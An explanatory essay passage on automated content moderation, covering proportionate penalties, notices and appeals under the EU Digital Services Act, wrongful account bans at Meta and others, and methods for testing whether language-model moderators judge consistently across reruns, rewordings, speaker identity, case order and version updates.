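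The preference for mild actions also depends on the settings. When MPC planned no more than one step ahead, it issued many bans early, because most of the activity lost through a ban comes later. With a low weight on proportionality, both moderators often chose actions outside the proportionate ranges.

Several of the simulation's assumptions favor mild penalties. The simulation treats the effects of warnings and removals as permanent and cumulative, and MPC intervened about seven times per user. The 10% effect of a warning comes from the Twitter experiment with followers of suspended users, and that experiment's lead author called the impact temporary. On Roblox, the advantage of longer suspensions shrank within three weeks. If warnings wear off, the simulated platform would need more of them or stronger penalties.

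The simulated moderators also don't count strikes, so nobody gets a heavier penalty because of earlier violations. They know exactly how harmful each post is, so they never punish someone because of a misreading. Banned users never return with new accounts. The study doesn't present either moderator as the best strategy for a real platform, and it leaves open what a platform should optimize.

### Whether a penalty may serve the platform's goals

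This system treats proportionality as one loss among several, so the moderator may deliberately choose a disproportionate penalty if the platform gains enough in return. In a simulated surge of harmful posts, like one around a contentious election, PID again had the lowest total loss, at 0.661 compared with 1.241 for the purely proportionate rule, but it responded to the more serious posts with stronger actions than before. A user could therefore get a heavier penalty for the same post because other people were behaving worse.

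This treats the user's penalty as a tool for managing everyone else. On von Hirsch's view, what someone deserves depends on the offense and perhaps on a clean record, not on the state of the platform. The user also can't predict the penalty, or argue against it by pointing to anything he did.

Defenders of such systems can reply that every ladder of sanctions is partly a means of preventing further violations. Platforms already choose between a three-day and a seven-day suspension by guessing at the effects, and replacing the guess with a measurement doesn't make the penalty less respectful. In the simulation, measuring the effects led to fewer bans, so refusing to consider them could mean punishing people more heavily for no benefit.

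That is a good argument for using predictions to design the ladder, but a weaker one for choosing each person's penalty separately, because a published ladder at least applies to everyone and lets people know the penalties in advance. The forum could run such a simulation before it sets its table of penalties, then apply the same table to every member.

A platform that still wants to adjust penalties case by case could turn half of the formula into a hard limit. The software could never choose an action when v is below that action's minimum, whatever the platform stood to gain, but it could still choose something milder than the range indicates. On the stable simulated platform, this limit would probably have had little effect on MPC's performance, because MPC already stayed almost entirely within the proportionate ranges.

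## Notice, reasons and appeal

A published table of penalties helps only members who know where they stand on it. Suppose the forum adds a point to Ana's record in January for calling someone an idiot, but never tells her. She first hears of it in March, when she mocks Victor and the forum blocks her from posting for a day. She had no chance to change her behavior, so the forum can't treat her March posts as a sign that she ignores warnings.

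On Facebook, people who got a warning when the company deleted their comment broke the rules less often afterwards, while hiding a comment without telling its author had no clear effect on the author. Giving no notice also makes mistakes harder to correct, because users who don't know about a wrong strike can't explain why it is wrong.

### What the notice should contain

Here are two notices the forum could send Ana for mocking Victor. The first is bad:

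> Your account doesn't follow our community guidelines. You can't post right now. Learn more about our rules.

The second is much better:

> You can't post or send messages until 6 p.m. on March 15, but you can still read the forum. On March 14 you replied "Still at it, genius?" to Victor. It was your twelfth mocking reply to him in two weeks (see all twelve). Rule 4 forbids following a member from thread to thread to mock them. This adds 2 points, which expire in a year. You already had 1 point from January 8, so you now have 3. At 5 points, you would be unable to post for seven days. Software made this decision. If it misread the exchange, you can tell us how, and a moderator will answer by noon tomorrow.

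With the short notice, Ana might conclude that "genius" is a banned word and keep following Victor around with other words. With the long one, she knows what to stop doing and what to argue if the finding is wrong, for example that Victor is an old friend who talks to her the same way.

The notice shouldn't get much longer than this. In Zhou and Young's Reddit study, long explanations correlated with more resistance, especially after harmful posts. This doesn't show that length caused the resistance, but it is a reason to leave out the lecture and link to the supporting posts.

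Code can fill in the dates, points and penalty from Ana's record. The model should supply only the rule and the words it relied on when it made the finding. If the forum asks it for a justification afterwards, it may produce a fluent one that had nothing to do with the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how American courts handle this problem with government agencies. A court judges an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, which the agency may later elaborate on but not replace. The forum can do the same. If a moderator decides on appeal that Ana didn't harass Victor but did spam the thread, that is a new finding, with its own notice and appeal.

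Heavier penalties need more explanation, because they rest on more decisions.

| Penalty | What the notice needs |
|---|---|
| Warning | The post, the rule, the points, their expiry date, the next penalty and how to appeal |
| Suspension | All of that, plus the end date, what the member can still do, and the earlier violations that count toward it |
| Permanent ban at 10 points | All of that, plus a way to contest each active strike, and to appeal and download posts without logging in |
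| Interim hold | What the forum is checking, what it has frozen, the deadline and how to reply. The forum has added no points yet |
| Ban that skips steps | The post, the rule, the published ground for an immediate ban, why a suspension wouldn't be enough, and how to appeal without logging in |

A member who goes through every step has received several notices by the time of the ban. When the forum skips steps, a single notice has to explain what several would have, to someone who may have had no idea that anything was wrong. That notice is also the hardest to write, because the forum can't send someone a copy of a child abuse image, and the police may ask it not to alert a suspect. The forum can usually still give the date and a neutral description, such as "the video you posted at 2:10 p.m. on June 3". An innocent parent could then at least work out which family video the software had misread.

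### What European law requires

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act makes much of this a legal duty for services offered in the EU. Article 14(4) requires them to enforce their own rules in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and to take into account the rights of everyone involved, which in Ana's case includes Victor. The article doesn't set penalties for particular violations, so a platform keeps a lot of freedom in designing its ladder of sanctions.

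#### Reasons

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to cover the facts, the rule, why the post breaks it, how long the restriction lasts, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. The user must get it no later than the day the restriction starts. Bulk commercial spam is exempt from this requirement.

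The article's list of restrictions doesn't include strikes. When a platform removes a post and adds a strike, it has to explain the removal, but the text doesn't expressly require it to tell the user if she is now one strike from a suspension. A designer could therefore comply with the article and still leave out the information the user most needs.

Platforms don't always explain even what the list covers. They file a version of their statements in a public database, and Brandes examined 25 of these from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. The sample is tiny, a language model did the coding with Brandes checking it, and users may have received fuller versions. Statements like these can get through because software can check that a field contains text, but not whether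 the text means anything.

#### Complaints and outside review

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. People who reported a post can complain too, so Victor could object if the forum didn't sanction Ana. A platform can fully automate its first decision, but it can't decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". Qualified staff must supervise those decisions.

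That requirement applies to the decisions themselves, and a decision that no person has looked at is hard to describe as anything but automated. A company might still argue that it complies by having employees oversee an appeals model, even if nobody reads most of the complaints. If an employee approves a hundred rejections with one click, the company meets the article's literal wording at most.

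Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21. This costs them little or nothing, and the platform has to take part in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding outcome. It normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. That is too slow to help someone serving a 30-day suspension, except by clearing their record before any later violation.

#### A ladder written into law

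Under Article 23, platforms must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. In deciding whether to suspend someone, the platform must consider at least the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, how serious the items were, and the person's intention where the platform can identify it.

Suppose two people each post ten manifestly illegal items in a month. The items make up 83% of one person's 12 posts and 0.2% of the other's 5,000. The first account seems to exist for illegal material, while the second may belong to someone careless. But if the second person's ten items were all threats against the same woman, gravity and intention should outweigh the low share. The Act gives no weights for these factors. The invented forum's rule is one reasonable way to combine them. It bans people for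 petty violations only when both the count and the rate are high, but for serious violations it considers only the count.

Article 23 doesn't rule out step-skipping. It covers only manifestly illegal content, and the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) leave platforms free to set stricter measures for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse if their terms say so. A permanent ban for breaking a platform's own rules falls under the general duty of proportionality in Article 14(4).

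The article also applies to people who keep filing baseless reports or complaints. After a warning, the platform must stop processing their submissions for a while. This gives platforms a lawful way to deal with someone who appeals everything, so they have less reason to cut off everybody's appeals.

Small companies are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23, but they must still give reasons. Article 12 also requires them to give users a way to contact the service that doesn't rely only on automated tools. A recital in *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's reprint of part of the Act, adds that services should tell people when they are talking to a chatbot.

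Enforcement has been slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026 the Commission made commitments from Meta binding and gave it four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge decisions. Reporting illegal content used to take 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta has promised to make the reporting tool accessible within two clicks.

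### Voluntary principles

A group of academics and advocacy organizations published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018 and revised them in 2021. The principles have no legal force, but they are stricter on appeals than the Act. The 2018 version calls for review by a person or panel not involved in the original decision, a chance to present new information, and an explanation of the result. Under that version, users should also be able to read the original notice after they lose their account. The revision calls on companies to consider faster appeals for time-sensitive posts, such as political content during an election.

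The Oversight Board issued principles in June 2026 with its decision on the man who threatened a journalist. It wants platforms to give users a dashboard with their account status, past violations and pending appeals. Each notice should arrive when the penalty starts, in a language the user understands, and should disclose any part that automation or a government request played. Users should be able to appeal in their own words. The Board also suggests labels such as "it's satire" for claiming an exception. Labels are quick to use, but anyone can select one, so they are more useful for showing the reviewer what to check than as evidence.

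The Board asks for less human review than the Santa Clara Principles do. It would prioritize "edge cases", especially bans for a single violation. Edge cases are hard to identify. Some models are very confident even when they are wrong, so a system that sends only low-confidence cases to people would miss many of the models' mistakes. Choosing cases by the severity of the penalty avoids this problem, because the forum always knows what the penalty is.

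### Bans without reasons, appeals without people

Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin recounts the case from a New York Times investigation. The Hansons run the business from Portugal, so under Article 20 Meta should also have told her about outside dispute settlement when it rejected the appeal.

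Jasmine Ault of Toronto got even less when Meta shut down her 20-year-old Facebook profile and her Instagram accounts in September 2026. Meta's explanation was that the Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again. She paid for a Meta Verified subscription to reach a person but got another chatbot, which told her she had used up her support interactions. These details come from The Canadian Press and CBC News, as summarized in SmarterArticles' blog post *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026). Ault suspects that someone tried to hack her account, but nobody outside Meta knows what the violation was supposed to be. Meta pointed The Canadian Press to a blog post about its support tools and didn't answer CBC.

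False accusations of child exploitation are the worst of these cases. In June 2025 Meta permanently disabled the Instagram account of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, after she shared a video that also showed her daughter. Meta rejected the appeal she filed minutes later. It restored the account and apologized after ABC News in Australia contacted the company, SmarterArticles reports. Athenia Rodney, who has run JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. According to Constantin, she sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of it worked until the Times intervened.

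So Meta could recognize these mistakes once someone looked at them. The journalist in the Oversight Board's case also had to go through people she knew at Meta before the company acted on the threats against her. Both the accused and the target got results only through channels that ordinary users don't have.

In many of the more than 750 public comments in that case, people told the Oversight Board that they never received an explanation, found no way to appeal, or lost their appeal moments after submitting it. The commenters chose to write in, so their number doesn't show how common wrongful bans are. The Board has received similar complaints since 2020, but its rules don't let it hear them as appeals.

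*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes a similar case from Germany, in which the Berlin journalist Fran Soza Martínez lost two Instagram accounts because Meta had disabled the Facebook account linked to them. When he clicked the link to appeal, he saw a message saying that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he hadn't submitted any.

In November 2025, creators complained that YouTube had wrongly terminated channels. Enderman, a technology YouTuber, said the company had mistakenly linked his channel to an unrelated one with copyright strikes. YouTube denied that automated enforcement was responsible and stood by most of the terminations it rechecked, though it restored some channels. Without seeing the evidence for such a link, neither the creator nor the public can tell who is right.

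#### Meta's answers

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals may have been wrong, and that the company was "often too slow to respond" to people it had wrongly restricted. In May 2025 Meta reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since late 2024.

Meta disputes that AI is making things worse. A spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. Even if all of that is true, more people could stay wrongly banned, because the result also depends on appeals. Suppose staff wrongly ban 100 people and human reviewers reinstate 40 on appeal, so 60 stay banned. If the new tools wrongly ban only 87 but automated appeals reinstate a tenth of them,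 about 78 stay banned. Meta hasn't published the figures needed to do this calculation with real numbers.

Meta said in March 2026 that people would keep a central role in its most critical decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. Ströbele Romero asked whether Meta guaranteed human oversight of appeals, and how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also judged the appeal. Meta said that it gives users the reasons the Act requires, but didn't answer those questions.

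### What happened when users went to an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the bodies certified under Article 21. It started with a one-time grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board and insists that it is independent of Meta, according to RTÉ. It began taking disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its most common kind. These are the figures up to March 2026 from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026):

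| Disputes about suspended accounts | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests from users | More than 14,000 |
| Within the centre's scope | More than 5,000 |
| Decided after seeing the content | Fewer than 150 |
| Share of those in which the centre disagreed with the platform | 35% |

In fewer than 3% of the eligible disputes, someone outside the platform saw what the user had supposedly done wrong. Some platforms told the centre that they couldn't find the post. Others sent the user's profile description instead, or argued that Article 21 doesn't cover bans for repeated violations, which the centre considers incorrect.

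When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can rule for the user by default. It made 7,378 such rulings in the year to March 2026, mostly about suspended accounts. Users who won often got nothing, because platforms can ignore the rulings. The centre doesn't have consistent data on how often platforms comply. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that, of more than 1,000 hate-speech disputes brought by civil-society groups, the centre knew of only a handful in which the platform had carried out the centre's decision.

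The process can work when the platform cooperates. TikTok suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech and sent the centre the post that had triggered the suspension. The centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and removing the strike, which TikTok did.

Even with full cooperation, the centre would lack the evidence to review some bans, because it asks only for the last post that broke the rules. That is the right evidence for a ban based on a single violation. But if someone loses an account at the tenth strike, the last post may be a clear violation while three of the earlier nine strikes were mistakes, so the centre would need the whole record. It also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it couldn't have helped someone in Rodney's position, even in the EU.

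Demand for Appeals Centre Europe's reviews is still growing. The centre received 43,000 disputes of all kinds between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), and has more than doubled its review team.

### Can individual appeals repair a mass system?

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron described many of these failures years before they reached social media. She wrote about American government systems that cut off people's benefits or put them on no-fly lists. Programmers changed the law when they translated it into code, and in Colorado they built hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. People received notices that didn't explain the decision, and the officials who heard their appeals tended to trust the computer.

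Citron wanted automated systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. She also wanted officials hearing an appeal to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's output, and agencies to test their software. Constitutional due process doesn't bind a private company like Meta, but her proposals fit these cases well as design requirements. An audit trail would have shown Ault which rule she had supposedly broken and given Appeals Centre Europe the posts it asked for.

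The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks focusing on individual cases is a mistake. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that platforms make far too many decisions for court-like appeals to keep up, and that correcting errors one at a time does little about their causes. Which decisions get reviewed also depends on who files an appeal. She wants regulators to look instead at how platforms design and check their systems. Platforms would publish their plans and report on how they carried them out, separate enforcement staff from those with business or political interests, and review similar complaints together.

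Her argument is strongest for small penalties. Suppose a bug gives 10,000 innocent people a strike. If 5% appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 400 strikes and leave 9,600 in place. Searching the records for every strike from the faulty version would find nearly all the wrongful strikes. Many people with a good case also choose not to appeal, like the hundreds of thousands who told Meta it had misunderstood their post but took the course to clear their strike anyway.

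It is much weaker for someone like Rodney. A review of Meta's child-safety system might have found its average accuracy excellent, and she would still have lost 17 years of work. Hackers had taken over her account, which was the decisive fact, and she was in the best position to point it out. It would also be cruel to tell a person falsely accused of exploiting children that the company will adjust its system next quarter.

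Appeals Centre Europe's experience supports part of each view. More than 7,000 default rulings are a lot of procedure for very few corrected mistakes, as Douek would expect. But the centre mostly failed because platforms didn't produce the record of the decision, the problem Citron set out to solve. Reviewing decisions in batches requires the same records, because an investigator can't find everyone affected by a faulty model if the platform can't find the post that got a single account closed.

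When an appeal succeeds, the forum should therefore look for similar mistakes and correct any small ones it finds without waiting for anyone to complain. Everyone who faces a long suspension or a ban should still get an individual hearing. The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how often the forum is wrong, because the people who appeal aren't typical of everyone it punishes.

### When the same model hears the appeal

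The Oversight Board says an appeal isn't effective if the platform runs "the same decision through the same automated process". Suppose the model has wrongly given out 100 strikes, 80 for expressions it misreads 95% of the time and 20 for close calls it flags half the time. Running it again would clear 4 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so 86 innocent members would lose their appeals. The 14 who won would owe it mostly to luck, and some guilty members whose posts were close calls would also win by luck.

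Having a different model review an appeal helps only if it makes different mistakes. All eight systems that Chance and Chang tested did worst on the same reclaimed slur, so a second model could easily repeat the first one's error and make the decision look better supported than it is.

New information matters more. If Ana writes that Victor teases her in the same way, and the first check missed messages he sent her months ago, code can fetch them so the model can judge a fuller exchange. But some explanations can't be checked this way. A model can't tell whether Ben and the other member watched a film together last night, for example, though a moderator can ask her. A model that accepts such explanations too readily will mainly reward people who argue well, as GPT-3.5's reversal on the pun suggests.

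The forum could let a second model cancel a warning or a low-grade point when the member's explanation matches messages on the forum. It shouldn't let any model reject an appeal, since a wrong rejection leaves an innocent member with the penalty. When a model cancels a point for an insult, the forum should tell whoever reported the insult, so that they can ask a moderator to look again. Otherwise members would soon learn which excuses the model accepts.

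Moderators can review every appeal on a small forum. If the forum penalizes 1,000 posts a day and a tenth of the penalties are appealed, reviewing them at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours. A platform with millions of daily removals would need thousands of reviewers, and it may have to review appeals of bans and long suspensions first. This workload is a reason to issue fewer doubtful strikes, for example by removing a post without a strike when the finding is uncertain.

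As in other reviews, the moderator should reach a view before seeing the model's, and then answer the member's argument. A reply such as "We reviewed your appeal and our decision stands" doesn't address that argument. Having a person review the appeal also doesn't guarantee the right result. Two of Meta's human reviewers reached opposite conclusions about a video of a 2023 speech in which a Pakistani politician called for the "hanging" of public officials, including himself. For a permanent ban, the forum could have two moderators decide separately and bring in a third if they disagree.

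## Testing whether a model's judgements are consistent

Ana can appeal the finding that she harassed Victor, but she can't tell whether the model would have cleared her if a moderator had worded Rule 4 slightly differently. Only the forum can test that, by giving the model the same case under different conditions and comparing the outcomes. A consistent model treats like cases alike regardless of the run, the wording, the model version or the user's identity. But a model that never flags anything is also perfectly consistent, so the forum has to check whether the model's decisions are right by comparing them with those of careful moderators.

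In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. The classifiers were about equally accurate on average, yet the decision on roughly 30% of posts depended on the seed. Human annotators had agreed unanimously on some of those posts. Arbitrary decisions were also more common for posts on LGBTQ topics than for posts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. The 30% covers disagreement among several classifiers, so it overstates how often any two of them would disagree. A forum that uses a ready-made language model doesn't pick a seed, but it makes similarly arbitrary choices when it words its rules or picks a model version.

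### The cases and the five tests

The invented forum could use a fixed set of 1,000 cases, with 200 at each of the four severity grades and 200 harmless posts that resemble violations. Two moderators should decide each case separately beforehand, and the forum should mark the cases they disagree on. Each case needs to include the thread and any other context the model normally gets.

Real cases alone leave gaps, because critical violations are rare on a small forum and some rules hardly ever come up. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to justify their decisions on 1,000 posts that Bluesky had moderated, about 40% of Bluesky's 177 rules were never cited by either model. The forum has to write test cases for rules like these. Otherwise it won't find out how the model applies them until a member gets banned.

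| Test | What changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Nothing | Same outcome |
| Rewording | The wording of the rules, but not their meaning | Same outcome |
| Identity | The author's name, dialect or politics | Same outcome, unless identity changes what the post means |
| Order | Which cases come before this one | Same outcome |
| Update | The model version | Same outcome, except where the new version corrects a mistake |

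### Counting the flips

The flip rate is the share of cases whose outcome differs between two conditions. Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The forum therefore has to subtract this rerun noise:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the change − flip rate on a rerun

Suppose the model assigns 60 of the 1,000 cases to a different rung when the forum reruns them, and 140 after the forum rewords the rules. The flip rates are 6% and 14%, so rewording accounts for 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. With 100 cases, the margin would be about 8 points, and the whole effect could be due to chance.

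The forum should then count the flips that change whether a user is banned. If there are 4 on a rerun and 19 after rewording, the excess is only 1.5 percentage points, but each of those flips could decide whether someone keeps an account.

The test should also count upgrades to critical separately from downgrades, because the forum should tolerate fewer downgrades. If the model wrongly upgrades a post to critical, a person will see the case before any ban. If it downgrades a real threat from critical to high, a member with a clean record gets a 24-hour suspension and perhaps nobody reviews the case. Even if the model downgrades none of the 200 critical cases, the true downgrade rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

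Whether a changed grade changes the penalty can depend on the member's record. If the model grades an insult low on one run and moderate on the next, a member with no points gets a warning either way, but a member with 8 points gets a 30-day suspension on the first run and a ban on the second. The forum should look up each grade in its penalty table for several different member records, including one just short of a ban.

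### Rewording the rules

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether models' verdicts stay the same when a safety policy is reworded but keeps its meaning. The models read the policy and logs of an AI agent's actions, then labeled each log safe or unsafe. The researchers reworded the policy by rearranging sentences, swapping in synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite kept the policy's meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. As a control, the researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

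| Model | Flips on a rerun | Excess flips after equivalent rewording | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59% |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips were rerun noise, and without subtracting that noise it would have looked like one of the least stable models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the test, showed no effect of rewording.

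Moving the exceptions affected Claude Haiku and DeepSeek most, adding 6.4 and 9.1 points. The paper gives 9.1 as the maximum for any equivalent rewrite, though its results list 10.4 for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A forum that edits its rules page should rerun its tests even if no rule has changed.

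Weng and colleagues conclude that models react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Their numbers don't support that, because the lenient policy changed at least 32% of verdicts, almost always in the right direction. They also call 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's flips unreasonable because those flips happened on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. But rewording added no flips for that model, so these are probably random variation between runs. The problem they found in the smaller models is real but modest.

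Gemini often returned output that the software couldn't read, and counting those failures as flips raises its excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points. A forum copying the method should count them, since a post without a readable finding still needs a decision. The forum also has to test with its own rules, because GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller models under the first policy but the least steady under a second one.

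#### Why severity grades are less stable than findings

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) compared 25 models, none of them from OpenAI, on 880 items. Each item came with two differently worded instructions for the same decision. Rewording lowered the models' agreement with themselves by 18.1 points on ratings from 1 to 5, by 5.7 points on yes-or-no questions about facts, and by 3.4 and 4.5 points when choosing the better of two texts.

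Most of that gap came from the scale. When the researchers merged the five ratings into "high" and "low", the loss shrank to 7.4 points. The forum's four severity grades are therefore likely to be less consistent than the finding that someone broke a rule. Most of the rating changes were a single step, but a step from low to moderate doubles the points on a member's record.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also show that subtracting rerun noise can mislead. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating on a rerun only 63% of the time, and rewording seemed to lower agreement by just another 0.2 points. Agreement was already so low that the effect of the wording hardly showed.

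For example, suppose the model flags a post 50% of the time under the old wording and 80% of the time under the new one. Two runs with the old wording differ 50% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). One run with each wording also differs 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8). The excess is therefore zero, even though the new wording makes a strike much more likely.

Running each wording twice helps separate the effect of the wording from rerun noise. Two runs with the new wording differ only 32% of the time, so the average rerun noise is 41%, and the two wordings disagree 9 points more often than that. When rerun agreement was below 90%, the researchers reported the result but did not interpret it. A forum whose model falls below that threshold should make the model more consistent before testing anything else.

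The test also has to use the same software as the live system. When the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50, agreement between its ratings on repeat runs fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording also shrank, from 20.6 to 12.4 points, so the less reliable system looked better on that measure.

### Changing who is speaking

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked 16 models to set prison sentences in Chinese criminal cases. They made 177,100 versions of 1,100 court documents by changing one legally irrelevant detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court had broadcast the trial. On average, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases (the paper also gives 18%). They didn't subtract the variation that comes from rerunning a model on the same document. Sentences were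 also set in months, so even a one-month difference counted as a change, and a forum with five levels of sanction should see fewer changes.

The direction of the changes is better evidence of unfairness. Of the 15 models in the main test, 14 had more statistically significant biases than chance would produce. When the defendant's sex made a difference, the models generally gave women lighter sentences. They tended to give heavier sentences to people registered as rural residents. Earlier research found both patterns in human courts. Models with more random output showed fewer significant biases, probably because the randomness hid them. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, and newer ones did no better than older ones.

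The forum should therefore check whether penalties get heavier or lighter, even when the excess flip rate is zero. Suppose 60 of 1,000 cases change rung on a rerun, and 60 change when volunteers rewrite the posts in another dialect. If the rewrite leads to a heavier penalty in 50 of those cases and a lighter one in 10, the model is treating speakers of that dialect worse. Without bias, 50 or more of the 60 changes would be toward a heavier penalty less than once in a million tests. Even a small bias per post matters, because false strikes add up to bans.

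People who speak both dialects should write the paired posts, because software may produce a caricature. Other speakers of both should check that the second version is no ruder than the first. To test for political bias, the forum can keep the insult and swap the party. The forum hides names and profile pictures from the model by default, though dialect and politics remain visible in the post itself. Swapping names or pictures should therefore change the model's judgements no more than rerunning the same post does. If the judgements change more than that, the names or pictures are reaching the model somehow.

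The outcome should sometimes change with the speaker's identity, as with the reclaimed slurs that Chance and Chang studied. These cases belong in a separate group, where a model fails if it ignores who is speaking. Without them, the forum might choose a model that looks fair because it punishes everyone who uses a reclaimed slur.

### Changing the order of cases

To save money, some developers put many posts into one prompt and ask for all the decisions together. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested this with 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. For five small models, shuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. Trivial changes to the prompt changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points fewer. For somewhat larger models, shuffling changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

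Average performance barely changed, because the model did better on some items in a new batch and worse on others. A forum that checks only overall accuracy would therefore miss the problem, even though a member could get a strike because of which other people's posts were in the same prompt as hers.

A model's previous decision can also affect its next one. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance. If moderation works the same way, a model would be slightly more likely to allow a post if it had just ruled that the one before it broke a rule.

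Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one per prompt. This takes less computation than it seems to, because the system can process the rules once and reuse that work for every post. The forum should judge every post this way, so that the order test only has to confirm that earlier cases don't affect later ones. If the prompt includes past decisions as examples, the test should shuffle those too. The messages in a thread have to stay in order, because an insult means something different after a provocation than before one.

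### Retesting after an update

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the main hypotheses and methods in advance, then had twelve models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the 1,000-point scale for the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet all twelve were about equally good at ranking the essays. Similarly, two models might agree on which posts are worse but still rate the same post differently, one as low severity and the other as moderate.

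All five version changes shifted how harshly the model graded. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

Those sample sizes don't carry over to moderation, because small shifts that are visible in a score out of 1,000 wouldn't show up in four severity grades. If an update changes 5% of the forum's grades, a set of 20 cases will show no change about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The size of the shifts may also differ, since essays and insults are very different. But the main lesson still applies, because a new version can move the boundary between two grades while still ranking posts sensibly.

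The evidence from moderation is less direct. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material that should need little or no moderation. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%, and a single model's treatment of one category varied over time. Most of these were refusals to answer rather than decisions about members' posts, but they show that a company's next model may be much stricter or more lenient than its last.

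An update can change individual decisions without changing overall accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no reliable change in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model. Even so, a new release could correct 30 errors in 1,000 cases and make 30 new ones. They compared versions with McNemar's test, which considers only the cases that one version got right and the other got wrong. An even split of 30 to 30 gives no evidence that either version is better, but 60 members would still get a different decision.

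The forum should keep the old version running until the new one has gone through the full set, and moderators should read every case that changed rung. It should also rerun a small sample every week, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. It also needs a backup in case its model becomes unavailable, as one of Sunkavalli's twelve models did halfway through the study.

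### Why voting removes noise but leaves bias

Running the model several times and taking the majority decision can reduce flips. Suppose the model correctly clears a harmless post 70% of the time. If the runs are independent, a majority of five clears it 84% of the time, and the chance that two five-run votes disagree is 27%, compared with 42% for two single runs.

If the model misreads another member's slang and flags her harmless post 95% of the time, a majority vote over five runs flags it 99.9% of the time. Voting favors the answer the model gives most often. This lowers the flip rate in both cases, but it protects the first member and makes a strike against the second almost certain.

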